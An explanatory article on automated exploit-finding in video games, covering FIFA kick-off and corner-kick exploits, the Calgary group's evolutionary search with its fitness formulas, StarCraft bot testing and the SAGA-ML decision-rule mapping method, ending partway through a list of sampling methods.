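# Automated search for exploitable strategies in video games, and the problem of defining unintended play

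## What exploits are and why developers search for them

An exploit in a video game is a strategy that the rules and software permit but that gives the player an advantage the game's designers did not want. Players usually find exploits after release, by accident or through trial and error. Since 2004, researchers and game companies have also written programs to find them earlier, first with evolutionary algorithms, later with other kinds of machine learning, and most recently with agents built on language models. Every such program needs a definition of what counts as an exploit, which has proved difficult to write.

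The football game FIFA 18, which Electronic Arts (EA) released in 2017, contained a notorious exploit for scoring from the kick-off. Gamereactor's *New FIFA 18 update patch to fix the kick-off glitch* describes the steps. The player passes the ball straight back to a midfielder, then to a defender, then out to the left or right back. By then, the player should have pressed L1 to send the winger on that side running forward. The player plays a through pass into the winger's path, runs on a little, and crosses the ball for a header. The routine worked at the start of a half and after every goal conceded, so anyone who had just fallen behind had an easy way to draw level.

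The trick had been in the game since its release, according to Twinfinite's *FIFA 18 Ultimate Team’s New Patch*. EA removed it by changing the game AI, the code that controls opponents and teammates. The patch made the defending side's forwards push up the field less after a kick-off and its defenders close the gap behind them, which left the attackers less room.

The kick-off goal was a sweet spot, an exploit that is simple and repeatable. Southey, Xiao and colleagues (2005) used the term in *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* for manoeuvres that score repeatedly with unreasonable ease. Simplicity matters because players have to carry out the exploit. Southey and colleagues point out that if a corner kick scored every time from one exact pixel, developers could probably ignore it, since nobody could hit that pixel reliably. They also looked for hard spots, situations in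 which success is harder than the designers want. FC 26, a later game in the same series under its new name, may have had a hard spot. Players complained that they could hardly stop a skilled dribbler near the penalty area, and EA responded by making defenders quicker and more responsive when they shadow an opponent.

### Bugs, exploits and cheating

A crash or graphical fault need not help a player win. For example, EA's *FC 26 v1.1.0 Update* (2025) lists a fault that made some textures appear incorrectly on certain Intel graphics chips, alongside changes to gameplay. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) sorts the faults described in 189 sources into 63 categories under eight headings, with separate headings for crashes, sound, network faults and game balance. It adds that a gameplay error need not be a software bug in the sense of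 a function returning the wrong value.

Some exploits depend on a coding error. In FIFA 19, footballers attempted bicycle kicks and similar volleys too often and scored from them too easily. EA's *Pitch Notes* attribute part of this to mistakes that let footballers who lacked the required agility rating or trait perform the kicks without the player holding the special button for them. A goal-kick exploit in the same game similarly arose because defenders failed to react to an attacker running behind them and the ball flew too fast on very long kicks.

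Other exploits consist only of legal moves. Each input works as the programmers intended, but a certain combination is too effective. In FC 27, players could get past defenders by chaining flicks of the ball, with little risk of losing it, and shots aimed at the nearer goalpost went in too often. EA's *Title Update v1.3.0 Pitch Notes* (2026) describe making both moves less effective and improving the goalkeepers' positioning. DSOGaming reported a stranger case in FIFA 18. Computer-controlled footballers who pushed or pulled an opponent could be sent off for a second yellow card, and people used this to beat the computer at the higher difficulty levels. EA's patch stopped the computer's side from receiving a second yellow card for these fouls, except when an attacker was alone in front of the goalkeeper.

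Cheating with outside software is different from using an exploit. An aimbot, a program that automatically points a player's weapon at opponents, gives an advantage that the game does not offer. Developers deal with this kind of cheating by detecting the software and banning its users, since changing the rules or the game AI would not help.

The line between a coding error and a legal move that works too well is not always clear. EA's repair of the bicycle kick corrected mistakes in the code and also increased the random error in the kicks, which had been more accurate than intended. The increase was a matter of taste about how often such a kick should work. To show the effect, the developers had the footballer Gareth Bale take 100 bicycle kicks in the game before the patch and 100 after it, and far more missed the net after the patch. The distinction still affects how soon an exploit is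 fixed. EA's *Closed Beta Feedback Update* (2026) promised continued fixes for bugs and "unintended behaviours" in the first weeks of FC 27 but held back large balance changes until players had settled into the game, so an exploit treated as a balance problem stays in the game longer.

### What a sweet spot does to a game

Southey and colleagues name challenge and fairness among the things that make a game enjoyable. A game should be neither so hard that it frustrates people nor so easy that it bores them, and a competitive game should give nobody a built-in advantage. A sweet spot damages both challenge and fairness. A player who knows the kick-off routine in FIFA 18 has little reason to learn the rest of the game, and when two people play each other, the one who knows the routine and is willing to use it wins.

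Knowledge of exploits spreads quickly, and public warnings can help spread it. On 28 September 2018, a FIFA 19 player posted clips on Twitter of opponents scoring with an unexplained glitch and asked others to pass the warning on. Dexerto's *A new potentially game-breaking glitch has been found in FIFA 19* noted that no tutorials were readily available, but people replying to the post already said they were using the glitch.

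Exploits can also return in later editions of a game. In FC 26, eight editions after FIFA 18, players again scored too many goals from kick-offs. PCGamesN's *Rejoice, a new FC 26 update* attributes this to footballers standing rigidly in formation at kick-offs instead of adjusting to one another as they do in open play, which leaves gaps that one or two attackers can run through. EA first made the defending team stand closer together for a short time after the kick-off. This was not enough, as EA's *October Feedback Update* (2025) acknowledges, so the next patch made the defending team's computer-controlled footballers mark their opponents more aggressively, but only at kick-offs.

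A year later the problem returned in FC 27. Output Lag's *EA FC 27’s first gameplay patch lands mid-November* (2026) reports that EA planned another fix, a defensive line that holds a higher position straight after the kick-off, and that the company warned that changing one system affects others. Defenders who step forward to close one space open another behind them, a trade-off that EA's own account of FC 27 describes for a different defensive tactic. A developer who has removed a sweet spot therefore cannot assume that it will stay removed, or that the fix has not created a new one.

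### Looking for exploits by hand

Developers usually find such faults through playtesting, in which a person, or a program standing in for one, plays the game to look for them. Southey and colleagues describe development teams that play their own game continuously as they build it and then employ many playtesters towards the end. Nearly two decades later, Butt and colleagues found that manual playtesting was still the most widespread method in the industry and that it relies on testers' tacit knowledge. A tester who scores an easy goal has to notice that it was easy, remember what led up to it, do it again and describe the steps well enough for a programmer to reproduce them.

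Chance makes testing for exploits by hand slow. A move that scores four times in five will fail one first attempt in five, and a tester who sees it fail may never try it again. A single success proves just as little, since a poor move sometimes works. Testers have to repeat a move many times to tell a sweet spot from luck, and they have to do so for different teams, settings and skill levels, and again after each change to the code. EA has said that a behaviour common in Division 7 of its online competition may be rare in Division 3, so a team of expert testers could miss behaviour that beginners often meet.

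The public spends far more time playing a game than testers can. If a million people each play for one hour, a hundred testers working eight hours a day would need 1,250 working days, about five years, to match them. Developers narrow the gap with a closed beta, in which invited players try an unfinished version. The beta for FC 27 exposed several exploits, but EA's published account of it includes nothing about kick-off goals, which players were scoring too often within weeks of the launch. Testing budgets are also tight, as Butt and colleagues note, and hiring more people is seldom an option.

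### How a program can search

Before a program can do any of this work, someone has to describe play in terms it can handle. In 2004, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues ran the first experiment to evolve sweet spots. Their paper, *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, treats play as a stream of inputs. At any moment the game is in a state *s*, which in a football game includes the position of every footballer, the ball, the score and the clock. The player gives an input *a*, which can be pressing nothing. The game then computes the next state, usually with the help of a random number generator, so the same pass from the same spot may land a little to the left and reach an opponent. An action sequence is a list of inputs *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ fed to the game in order. It produces a sequence of states *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ that differs somewhat from run to run. One kind of sweet spot is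 an action sequence that leads to success in a large share of its runs.

A program cannot try every sequence of inputs. With ten possible inputs, there are 10²⁰ sequences of only twenty inputs, and a whole match takes tens of thousands. A genetic algorithm instead samples this space by a process loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with a set of random action sequences, called candidates, and runs each one in the game. A fitness function scores each candidate by how close it came to the result the searcher wants, and the program ranks the candidates by score. Because chance affects the game, the program may run a candidate several times and add up the results. It keeps the better candidates and makes new ones from them. Crossover joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another, so that (pass, up, pass, shoot) and (left, pass, up, shoot), cut in the middle, give (pass, up, up,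 shoot). Mutation replaces a single input at random. The program then ranks the new set and repeats the cycle, often for many generations. This method works without any understanding of football, but it requires a fitness function that rewards partial success, because otherwise nearly all of the random sequences at the start would score equally badly.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It normally produces a policy, a rule that picks an input according to the current state, whereas the genetic algorithm just described produces a fixed list of inputs. A policy can therefore react when a pass goes astray. The people who set up the training choose the rewards, perhaps 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. The program plays, at first more or less at random, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward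 become more likely. Many versions maximise a discounted sum, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal loses about a tenth of its value if it comes ten steps later and nearly two thirds if it comes a hundred steps later, so training favours quick goals. The formula doesn't distinguish a goal that took skill from one that came out of a gap in the defence. If using the gap yields a larger sum and the program happens to find it, training makes the policy more likely to use it.

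Both methods produce behaviour that must then be judged correct or faulty. Software testers call whatever makes this judgement a test oracle, which may be a person, a written specification or a few lines of code. A crash is trivial to judge because the program has stopped running, and a pocket calculator's output can be checked against a table of correct answers. A goal from a sweet spot is much harder to judge because it looks like any other goal on the scoreboard. The problem is how often the shot succeeds and how little it demands of the player. Of the 78 academic works on game testing that Butt and colleagues selected, 20 did not clearly explain how their method detected a bug.

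### A search without a written target

A designer can sometimes state what a game should do in a form that a program can check. For example, Southey and colleagues suggest that the game should take less than eight hours, or that a player should win with no more than 40 percent of their health remaining. But much of the time, they write, the designer is balancing "an array of loosely defined goals". Butt and colleagues list the lack of predefined goals as one of the game-testing problems that contribute to games failing.

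The kick-off goal shows why it is hard to list forbidden plays in advance. Real footballers occasionally score straight from a kick-off, so a rule against all such goals would be wrong. EA objected that there were too many. It made its FC 26 repairs for the Competitive setting and left the Authentic setting alone to keep it closer to real football, so the same passes leading to the same goal could need a repair in one setting but not in the other.

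Designers may also state an intention only after someone has gone against it. In the FC 27 beta, defenders chasing an opponent could press the shoulder-challenge button repeatedly until a challenge triggered. EA made repeated presses slow the defender down, and explained when announcing the change that the challenge should work best alongside the ball carrier, not from behind. A search program could have tested for breaches of that rule during development if someone had written it down.

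Researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by searching for something they can measure, such as a goal, a high score or a state the program has not visited before, and letting people judge which results are exploits. These measures seldom match what designers consider unwanted. When Chan and colleagues searched FIFA 99 for ways to score, the designers accepted many of the results because they were realistic football that a human player would struggle to repeat. Only some of the results needed a change to the game AI.

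## FIFA 99: evolving button sequences that score goals

FIFA 99 was several editions out of date by the time Chan and colleagues tested it in 2004. EA had given the game a programming interface that let outside software control the footballers. The researchers, four from the University of Calgary and one from EA, extended it so that their program could read more of the game's state and feed in action sequences. Their longer-term aim was for the industry to adopt learning programs, and they thought it might do so first for testing games. Game companies were reluctant to sell games whose AI could learn, because they could not predict how well it would play against people.

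### Why a tree of moves would not work

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. Each position branches into a new one for every legal move, and the program compares the positions at the ends of the branches. Chan and colleagues rejected this method for FIFA 99, partly because chance affects the result of each input, so a branch would not lead to a single known position. Trees can include chance, as they do in backgammon programs, but two dice have only 21 different results, while a football can land almost anywhere.

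The other difficulty is the number of branches, which grows twelvefold at every step with the twelve inputs the researchers used. Chess programs handle large numbers of branches by predicting which moves are worth following, but Chan and colleagues considered such predictions nearly impossible for commercial games. Without them, a tree search just lists possibilities one after another.

They also considered a standard software testing method, writing tests that run every branch of the program's code. This involves the same large numbers, and it has little to do with what a designer expects of the game. Tests could run every line of the defenders' code without showing that the same cross beats the defenders every time.

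A genetic algorithm needs no predictions, because it plays each sequence in the real game and scores what actually happened.

### How the program scores a sequence

Each candidate is a list of *m* actions chosen from twelve: do nothing, pass, shoot, switch control to another footballer, or move in one of eight directions. In many games, the legal actions depend on the state, so a small change to a legal list can make it illegal. Chan and colleagues avoided this by storing each action as a number. If a state allows 12 actions and the stored number is 14, the program divides 14 by 12 and uses the remainder, 2. Every list of numbers is therefore playable, even after crossover and mutation.

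The tester then writes an unwanted-behaviour condition, a formal test that is true or false for a given sequence of game states. For the kick-off experiments, the condition was true if the team scored from the kick-off without the ball going out of play or reaching the opponents. Each kind of unwanted behaviour needs its own condition and its own search. A condition can also describe a state that designers only want to examine, such as the starting point for another test.

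To reward partial success, Chan and colleagues added a measure called near_goal, which estimates how far a failed run was from meeting the condition. They laid four overlapping zones over the field:

- Zone 1 runs from the opponents' goal to the edge of the penalty area.
- Zone 2 is the third of the field nearest that goal.
- Zone 3 is the opponents' half.
- Zone 4 is the whole field.

Each zone has a penalty value, and the program uses the smallest zone that contains the footballer with the ball. After each action, it computes

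near_goal = (distance to the opponents' goal) × (zone penalty), if the team had the ball in this state or the one before it

near_goal = max_penalty, otherwise

The value of max_penalty is larger than any distance multiplied by any zone penalty, so losing the ball is always worse than being far from goal. Looking back one state keeps a pass from counting as a lost ball the moment it leaves the passer's foot.

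If the zone penalties are equal, or grow with the distance from goal, the search favours sequences that rush forward. Chan and colleagues made them slightly higher close to goal, to hold the team back for a while and catch the opponents off guard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field is 105 metres long and the penalties are 1.1 in zone 3 and 1.2 in zone 2. A footballer standing just outside zone 2, 35 metres from goal, has a near_goal value of 38.5. One step forward raises it to about 42, and it doesn't drop below 38.5 again until he is within 32 metres of goal.

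The score for one run of a candidate, single_fit, depends on whether the run succeeded:

single_fit = *j*, if the condition first becomes true after action *j*

single_fit = the sum of near_goal after each of the *m* actions, if the condition never becomes true

The program plays the candidate *k* times from the same saved state and adds up the results:

fit = single_fit(run 1) + single_fit(run 2) + … + single_fit(run *k*)

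A low score is good. A successful run can never score more than *m*, while a failed run usually scores many times that.

All numbers in this example are invented. Each candidate has 20 actions and the program plays it three times. While the team holds the ball 40 metres from goal, near_goal is 44. After the team loses the ball, near_goal is 200 for every remaining action.

| Candidate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | fit |
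|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always scores at action 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| B: always scores at action 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| C: scores at action 8 twice, loses the ball once | 8 | 8 | 3,064 | 3,080 |
| D: keeps the ball 40 metres out and never scores | 880 | 880 | 880 | 2,640 |

Candidate A ranks above B because it scores sooner. Short sequences help developers work out why a play succeeds, since there are fewer actions to examine. Candidate C is the fastest when it works, but its third run has six actions at 44 and fourteen at 200, which gives it a poor total. Penalizing unreliable sequences this way suits a search for sweet spots, where a move has to work nearly every time.

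However, the formula ranks candidate D, which never scores, above C, which scores in two runs out of three. A search that ranked candidates this way could spend some of its time breeding sequences that are only good for keeping the ball. Chan and colleagues also stored how many of a candidate's runs met the condition, and the program used that count to choose which candidates to report to the tester, so a sequence like D would never appear in the results.

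### Repairing the action that lost the ball

Because the program adds up near_goal after every action, a sudden jump in the value also shows where a run went wrong. The program can then change the sequence at that point instead of at a random one. Chan and colleagues call the operators that do this targeted mutation and targeted crossover.

In the failed run of candidate C, near_goal jumps from 44 to 200 at the seventh action. The measure looks back one state, so this means the team lost the ball at the sixth. Targeted mutation replaces the sixth action with a randomly chosen one. Targeted crossover cuts the list at that position and attaches the rest of another candidate. If a candidate loses the ball at different points in different runs, the program uses the earliest. In FIFA 99, it applied the targeted operators four times as often as the ordinary ones.

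With repairs of this kind, the search may settle too early on a sequence that small changes cannot improve, even though a quite different sequence would do better. Chan and colleagues accepted this risk because their early experiments without the targeted operators had not been very successful, but they did not publish a direct comparison for FIFA 99. Two years later, *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior* (Denzinger and Kidney, 2006) compared several operators in a simulator of rescue work after an earthquake and found that fairly standard ones were enough to expose faults in a team of programs written by students. The targeted operators may matter more in football, where losing the ball once can ruin the rest of the sequence.

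### Goals from the kick-off

Chan and colleagues ran several series of tests with *k* = 10. At first they kept every sequence that scored in all ten of its runs, and each series produced at least one. But when they replayed these sequences at normal speed to watch them, some did not score.

One cause was FIFA 99's random number generator, which was "not so random" when the program called it very often in a short time. Ten runs in quick succession could therefore be more alike than ten separate attempts by a player.

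Luck could have had the same effect, even with a perfect generator. A sequence that scores half the time will score ten times in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, and a genetic algorithm tries many sequences.

The researchers added a second test, in which the program played each of the chosen sequences another 100 times, with short delays to avoid the fault in the generator, and kept only those that scored at least 80 goals. A sequence that scores half the time has practically no chance of passing. The extra runs took little time because few sequences got that far. Across all the series, about 100 sequences passed.

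That figure counts some closely related sequences separately, and three of the four that Chan and colleagues describe in detail share the same build-up. It also leaves out sequences that failed the first test, which probably removed some reliable plays along with the lucky ones. A sequence that scores nine times in ten has only a 35 percent chance of scoring in all ten runs.

The search improved on its own results across the three related sequences. In each, an attacker receives the ball in the middle with one defender and the goalkeeper to beat. In the earliest version, he dribbles close to the goalkeeper, who fouls him, and the ball rolls on into the goal. The search then evolved a second version in which the attacker feints so that the goalkeeper misses him, then walks the ball over the line, which is a little risky because a defender is still close by. In the third version, he feints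 and immediately kicks the ball into the empty net, before the defender can intervene.

The fourth sequence exposed a clearer fault. After some passing around midfield, a winger kicks the ball hard towards the goal line near the corner and races a defender for it. The ball slows a lot but still looks as if it will go out, and the defender stops hurrying. The winger reaches the ball just before it crosses the line and centres it to an unmarked teammate near the goal, who scores.

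Chan and colleagues thought this would be realistic, even amusing, if it happened once in a match. A human defender would presumably chase the ball the next time, but the defender in FIFA 99 keeps making the same mistake.

All the sequences follow a similar course. The team plays around midfield for some time, then makes a long pass to a footballer further forward. Often after some dribbling and short passes, someone close to goal gets a good chance to shoot. The zone penalties, which the researchers had chosen to hold the team back, may partly explain the long spell in midfield. That spell also gives the opponents plenty of opportunities to intercept the ball, but they seldom do. Chan and colleagues suggest making interceptions more likely, which could weaken many of these plays at once.

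### Corner kicks

The kick-off experiments left out corner kicks, which require the player to choose a direction and height as well as press a button. In FIFA 99, a corner kick takes three numbers: two coordinates for the aim and an angle above the ground. In 2005, Denzinger, Loose and colleagues extended the method to such actions in *Dealing with parameterized actions in behavior testing of commercial computer games*. All four researchers, including John Buchanan of EA, had worked with Chan on the first study.

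If they had put the kick at the head of the list like any other action and let mutation change its three numbers, the search would have had to find a good kick and a good continuation at the same time, with a single score for the pair. A promising kick might have been lost because a bad continuation followed it. Early in the search, when most kicks are bad, the targeted operators would also have kept modifying the kick instead of the rest of the sequence.

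Denzinger and colleagues therefore evolved two populations together, 20 corner kicks and 10 action sequences to follow them. In each generation, the program tried every sequence once with every kick, for a total of 200 runs. A sequence's score was the sum of its results with all 20 kicks, so it did well only if it worked with several of them. A kick's score included its results with all ten sequences and 20 times the value of near_goal immediately after the kick, so a kick that gave the ball straight to the defenders scored badly whatever came next.

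The condition was broader than before and was met if the team scored or the referee awarded a penalty. The program ran each pair of kick and sequence only once per generation, so a single success was enough to select a pair for the second test, which again required at least 80 successes in 100 runs. Every search found at least one pair that passed this test by scoring goals, and usually several that won penalties.

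These are the three shortest scoring sequences that the researchers found. In their experiments, all three scored every time.

| Corner kick (x, z, angle) | Inputs after the kick | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| −1954, −620, 28.1° | left, shoot | 3 min 15 s |
| −1954, −620, 28.1° | diagonally down and right, up, shoot | 3 min 13 s |
| −2097, −880, 27.5° | left, down, diagonally down and right, shoot | 7 min 22 s |

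In the shortest sequence, an attacker controls the ball, moves left to avoid the goalkeeper, who is about to come out, and shoots. The same search produced the first two sequences, finding the longer one two seconds before the shorter. Denzinger and colleagues present this as an example of the formula's bias toward short sequences.

The shortest sequence looks much more like a sweet spot than the long plays from the kick-off do, because it has only two inputs after the corner kick. But a person might struggle to reproduce that kick, since players cannot type in −1954 and −620. They have to aim with an on-screen control, which Denzinger and colleagues say can require quite some skill. Southey and colleagues noted in their own analysis of FIFA 99 that a target hardly matters if players cannot hit it reliably. Denzinger and colleagues report no tests of how far the kick could miss its target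 before the play stopped working, so it is unclear how useful it would have been to a player.

The researchers had added penalties to the condition with the kick-off in mind, and did not expect many from corners. Yet the search found more sequences that won a penalty than sequences that scored. The penalty sequences were longer but turned up earlier in the search.

In one sequence, the program takes the corner, enters a few movements, and then presses the button that switches control to a different attacker. The game's AI takes over the attacker who is trying to bring the ball under control and steers him almost out of the penalty area. At the end of the sequence, control switches back to him just as a defender brings him down from behind, slightly inside the area. The defender had no need to foul him, since he was already on his way out.

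Several other sequences also won penalties by leaving the key attacker to the game's AI. People seldom play like this because they normally want to control the footballer with the ball, so testers would have had little reason to give up control of him on purpose. Once somebody has described the trick, though, players can easily switch footballers by pressing a button. Denzinger and colleagues thought a developer would want to change this behaviour, or let players exploit it only once or twice.

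### Were the goals exploits?

Both studies used a goal as a stand-in for unintended play, and the second also used a penalty. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that "being able to score is not really unwanted"; they chose scoring to demonstrate the method.

The repeat runs made the search fit the idea of a sweet spot better, because they separated plays that score occasionally from plays that score nearly always. But a play that scores reliably is not necessarily an exploit. Professional footballers score most of their penalty kicks, and a game that reproduced this would be working as its designers intended.

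People then judged the sequences by realism and difficulty. Chan and colleagues do not say how many of the roughly 100 sequences failed on realism and needed a change to the game AI. They also chose not to reveal too many of the behaviours that the designers considered unwanted, even though the game was old. Neither they nor the designers regarded the four plays they describe as big problems. The paper shows convincingly that the search could find reliable ways to score, but its evidence that the search found serious exploits is much weaker, because the worst examples may have been withheld.

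Many of the sequences were also hard for people to repeat with good enough timing, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The program enters each input at exactly the right moment and has no reaction time, whereas a person has to watch the play and time every press. Later researchers dealt with this during the search itself. For example, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, let their program act only on every fifth frame of NHL 26 and smoothed its stick movements.

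Unlike a fixed list of inputs, a person can see that the defender by the goal line is still running and do something else. Someone who understood the winger play might therefore make it work with less exact timing than the program needed. Neither study had people try the sequences under controlled conditions, so the share of them that players could have used is unknown.

Denzinger and colleagues planned to move away from scoring. Newer FIFA games included star footballers with special moves modelled on real people, and the designers had particular expectations of how these footballers should behave. Human testers found it hard to create the game situations needed to check those expectations, and the researchers saw this as an obvious use for their method. A condition based on one of those expectations would have matched the designers' intentions much more closely than one based on goals.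 However, the University of Calgary's *Bibliography for our works on using learning of behavior*, which runs to 2020, lists no later football study.

### From football to StarCraft

Only four of the 18 works in that bibliography are about computer games. The others apply the same idea to systems such as operating systems, harbour patrols, wireless networks and energy policies. In some of these fields, the unwanted event is easier to define than in a football game, where a goal may or may not be a fault. For example, a harbour patrol has clearly failed if a boat gets past it.

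In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, Kidney and Denzinger searched without defining unwanted behaviour at all. They tested a team of rescue robots, programmed by students, that had to dig survivors out of the rubble in a simulated city. The search evolved a second team of robots, which helped the students' team in some experiments and got in its way in others. The researchers set the unwanted-behaviour condition to be always false, so the search only tried to raise or lower the number of survivors for whom the students' team earned points. Some of the hostile teams caused breakdowns in cooperation among the students' robots. Because the search had no definition of these breakdowns, someone had to recognise them afterwards.

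*Exploratory Testing For Unwanted Behavior Using Evolutionary Learning Techniques* (Denzinger, 2007) presents the method as a way to build tools that help human testers explore a system. On his university web page *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, Denzinger adds that specifications of what should not happen are usually rather vague. He also cites the theoretical result that no general method can predict whether even a precisely defined event will ever occur in a system. A search that finds no exploit therefore does not prove that the game has none.

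The group later returned to games with work on strategy games, in which each side commands many units at once. Generating a random list of actions separately for each unit rarely produces teamwork. *Improving Testing of Multi-Unit Computer Players for Unwanted Behavior using Coordination Macros* (Atalla and Denzinger, 2009) added ready-made group manoeuvres, called macros, that the search could use as single actions. In tests against computer players written for a competition in the strategy game ORTS, the search found weaknesses much faster with macros and found some it had missed without them.

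Blackadar and Denzinger (2011), in *Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries*, applied the method to programs that had competed in 2010 at the strategy game StarCraft. They used three battle scenarios, each with a fixed set of units on both sides. Each candidate contained a list of 300 actions for each of its units, one per second, so a battle lasted at most five minutes. The search ran for 10 generations of 20 candidates.

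Success again depended on the macros. Without them, the search beat none of the entries. With macros for single units, such as moving within range of the weakest enemy and attacking it, the search won one of the ten match-ups in which the opponent didn't crash. When the researchers added group macros, such as gathering all units together, it won all ten.

Blackadar and Denzinger first searched for any victory, but a narrow win did not always show what was wrong with the losing program. They changed the condition to require a victory with a set number of units still alive.

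The most striking result was against FreScBot, which had won both tournaments that the scenarios came from. In the largest scenario, the search beat it with 24 of its 28 units surviving. The search gathered its soldiers often to keep them together, while FreScBot's advanced in a long line and arrived a few at a time. They fought at the top of a ramp, where the search's units stood on higher ground and were harder to hit. FreScBot did not appear to account for the terrain. In a smaller scenario, FreScBot split its army into three groups and never reunited them, and the search defeated them one after another.

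Other entries had different faults. UTPABroncScript kept its units in a corner and sent two out to explore. The rest did nothing while the search's army destroyed the two scouts. ItClusters pulled damaged units back to protect them, which left too few in the fight.

Three of the programs crashed during the tests. Sherbrooke crashed in every scenario within the first five games, always at the start of a new game. Blackadar and Denzinger suspected it did not clear its memory properly between games. Windbot crashed in one scenario immediately after losing its last unit, perhaps because its programmers had assumed the game would end at that point, when it ran for one more frame. The researchers could reproduce the crashes at will.

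A competition entry is meant to win, so a heavy defeat is clearly a fault. The unwanted-behaviour condition therefore matched the programmers' intentions far better here than in FIFA 99. Blackadar and Denzinger note that this does not hold for games people play for fun. An opponent in such a game should sometimes lose, and human testers would still have to decide whether a weakness is worth fixing.

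They also describe a limitation that affects developers more directly. The search concentrates on the first weakness it finds and usually cannot find another until someone fixes that one. In 2017 the Calgary group published a remedy that penalized candidates resembling a test that had already exposed a fault. The group tried it on wireless networks for farms, where it led to substantially different tests.

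## FIFA 99: mapping the positions from which scoring is too easy

An evolved action sequence shows a developer one way to score, but not whether a slightly different kick would also have worked or how much of the field has the same weakness. Around the time of the Calgary experiments, Southey and colleagues at the University of Alberta studied the same game with SAGA-ML (semi-automated gameplay analysis by machine learning), a program that estimates the chance of scoring across a whole situation. John Buchanan of EA worked on both projects.

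Xiao (2007) argues in *Applying Machine Learning and Selective Sampling Techniques to Game Software Testing* that game companies prefer a general summary of a game's behaviour to a collection of single plays. SAGA-ML summarises behaviour in one small part of the game, called a scenario, at a time. In the corner-kick scenario, it predicts whether the attackers will probably score, for each spot where the ball might land.

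### How the program builds a map

SAGA-ML treats the game as a black box. It feeds in a situation and some inputs, observes the result, and repeats this in a loop:

1. The program picks random points in the scenario and plays them in the real game.
2. A learning algorithm summarises the results as a set of if-then rules.
3. If the rules have stopped changing, or time has run out, the program passes them to a display for the designer.
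4. Otherwise it uses the rules to choose new points, for example near the boundary between scoring and not scoring.
5. It plays the new points, adds the results to the old ones and returns to step 2.

In the corner-kick scenario, a point is a landing spot with two coordinates, *x* and *y*. Because chance affects FIFA 99, the program tests each point ten times. Xiao counted a point as scoring if at least four of the ten kicks led to a goal. A single label is unreliable, since a point with a true scoring chance of 30 percent would pass about 35 percent of the time. A rule that covers many neighbouring points reduces some of this error.

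Xiao started with 100 points and added 30 in each round, which comes to 31,000 kicks after 100 rounds. Xiao estimates that a tester playing the ordinary game needs at least ten seconds to reach a corner kick, so setting up that many by hand would take about 86 hours.

The rules come from C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds a decision tree. It looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the scoring points from the rest, such as whether *x* is at most −336, and then splits each of the two groups again in the same way. Every path through the tree becomes a rule, and C4.5 drops any conditions that the rule doesn't need. Xiao gives this set as an example for the corner kick, with positions in the game's own units:

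| Rule | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* ≤ −336 | No goal |
| 2 | *y* ≤ 2082 | No goal |
| 3 | *y* ≤ 2105 | Goal |
| 4 | 552 < *x* ≤ 641 and *y* > 2234 | Goal |
| Default | Anything else | No goal |

The first rule that fits a kick decides the prediction. For a kick to *x* = 0, *y* = 2090, rules 1 and 2 do not fit but rule 3 does, so the attackers will probably score. On the field, these rules form two rectangles where the attackers will probably score. One is 23 units deep, from *y* = 2082 to *y* = 2105, and runs from *x* = −336 to the edge of the area tested. The other is 89 units wide and begins at *y* = 2234.

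The accuracy of the edge at *y* = 2105 depends on how close the nearest tests are. If the closest kicks so far had landed at 2095 and 2115, the true edge could lie anywhere between them. The program therefore tries more kicks on both sides. If a kick to 2110 also scores, the next set of rules will probably move the edge outwards. Where two scoring rectangles overlap, Southey and colleagues merge them into one region and test only its outer edge, because any boundary inside the region has scoring areas on both sides.

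A designer can compare rules like these with how the game is supposed to work. For example, Southey and colleagues describe a designer who believes that nobody can score from more than six metres away and can check that belief against the learned rules. Long lists of rules are hard to read, especially when the rules overlap and their order matters, and many designers are not programmers. The Alberta group therefore built SoccerViz, which draws the rules as areas on a football field. The designer can select a tested point and watch it play out in FIFA 99. Southey and Holte (2005), in *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis*, expected designers to look for peculiar rules, watch the plays behind them, change the game and retest the same points.

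### What the game has to supply

SAGA-ML can be reused for other games, except for its abstraction layer, the code that connects it to a particular game. This layer turns the program's numbers into a starting position and a player's actions, runs the game, and returns the measurement the designer wants, such as whether the attackers scored.

The layer must also describe the situation in suitable numbers. FIFA 99 stores each footballer's position as two coordinates, but the result of a shot depends on the distance between shooter and goalkeeper and on the angles to the goalkeeper and the goalposts. C4.5 splits its data on one number at a time, so it can express "within five metres of the goalkeeper" as a single condition if distance is one of the numbers. With coordinates alone, the same condition involves four numbers, and C4.5 has to approximate it with many small boxes.

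For the corner kick, Xiao also changed the game, using source code from EA. Every kick came from the same corner and went to the spot the program chose, and the attacker who received the ball had to shoot with his first touch. These changes kept the runs short and made them easier to compare, but the map leaves out plays in which the attacker controls the ball before shooting, as he does in the shortest of Calgary's evolved corner-kick plays.

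Southey and colleagues had to explore a lot of unfamiliar code to write the layer. They expected it to be much less work for a game's own developers, who already know which numbers determine what happens in the game.

### Choosing where to look next

Random sampling usually finds large regions but can miss small ones. If a scoring region covers 5 percent of the possible landing spots, at least one of 100 random kicks will almost certainly land in it. If it covers 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that all 100 miss. The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because the same number of points has to cover a much larger space.

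Xiao, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Software Testing by Active Learning for Commercial Games*, proposed using the learned model to choose the next tests, a method known as active learning. Xiao's thesis compares random sampling with five ways of doing this, which fall into three groups:

- Uncertainty sampling picks points where the model puts the chance of scoring closest to 50 percent.
- Committee methods train several decision trees on different versions of the data and favour points on which the trees disagree. Xiao tried three of these, called bagging, boosting and BootstrapLV.
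- Xiao's own rule-based method tests rule boundaries, rules supported by few points, the surroundings of points that contradict a rule, and areas that only the default rule covers.

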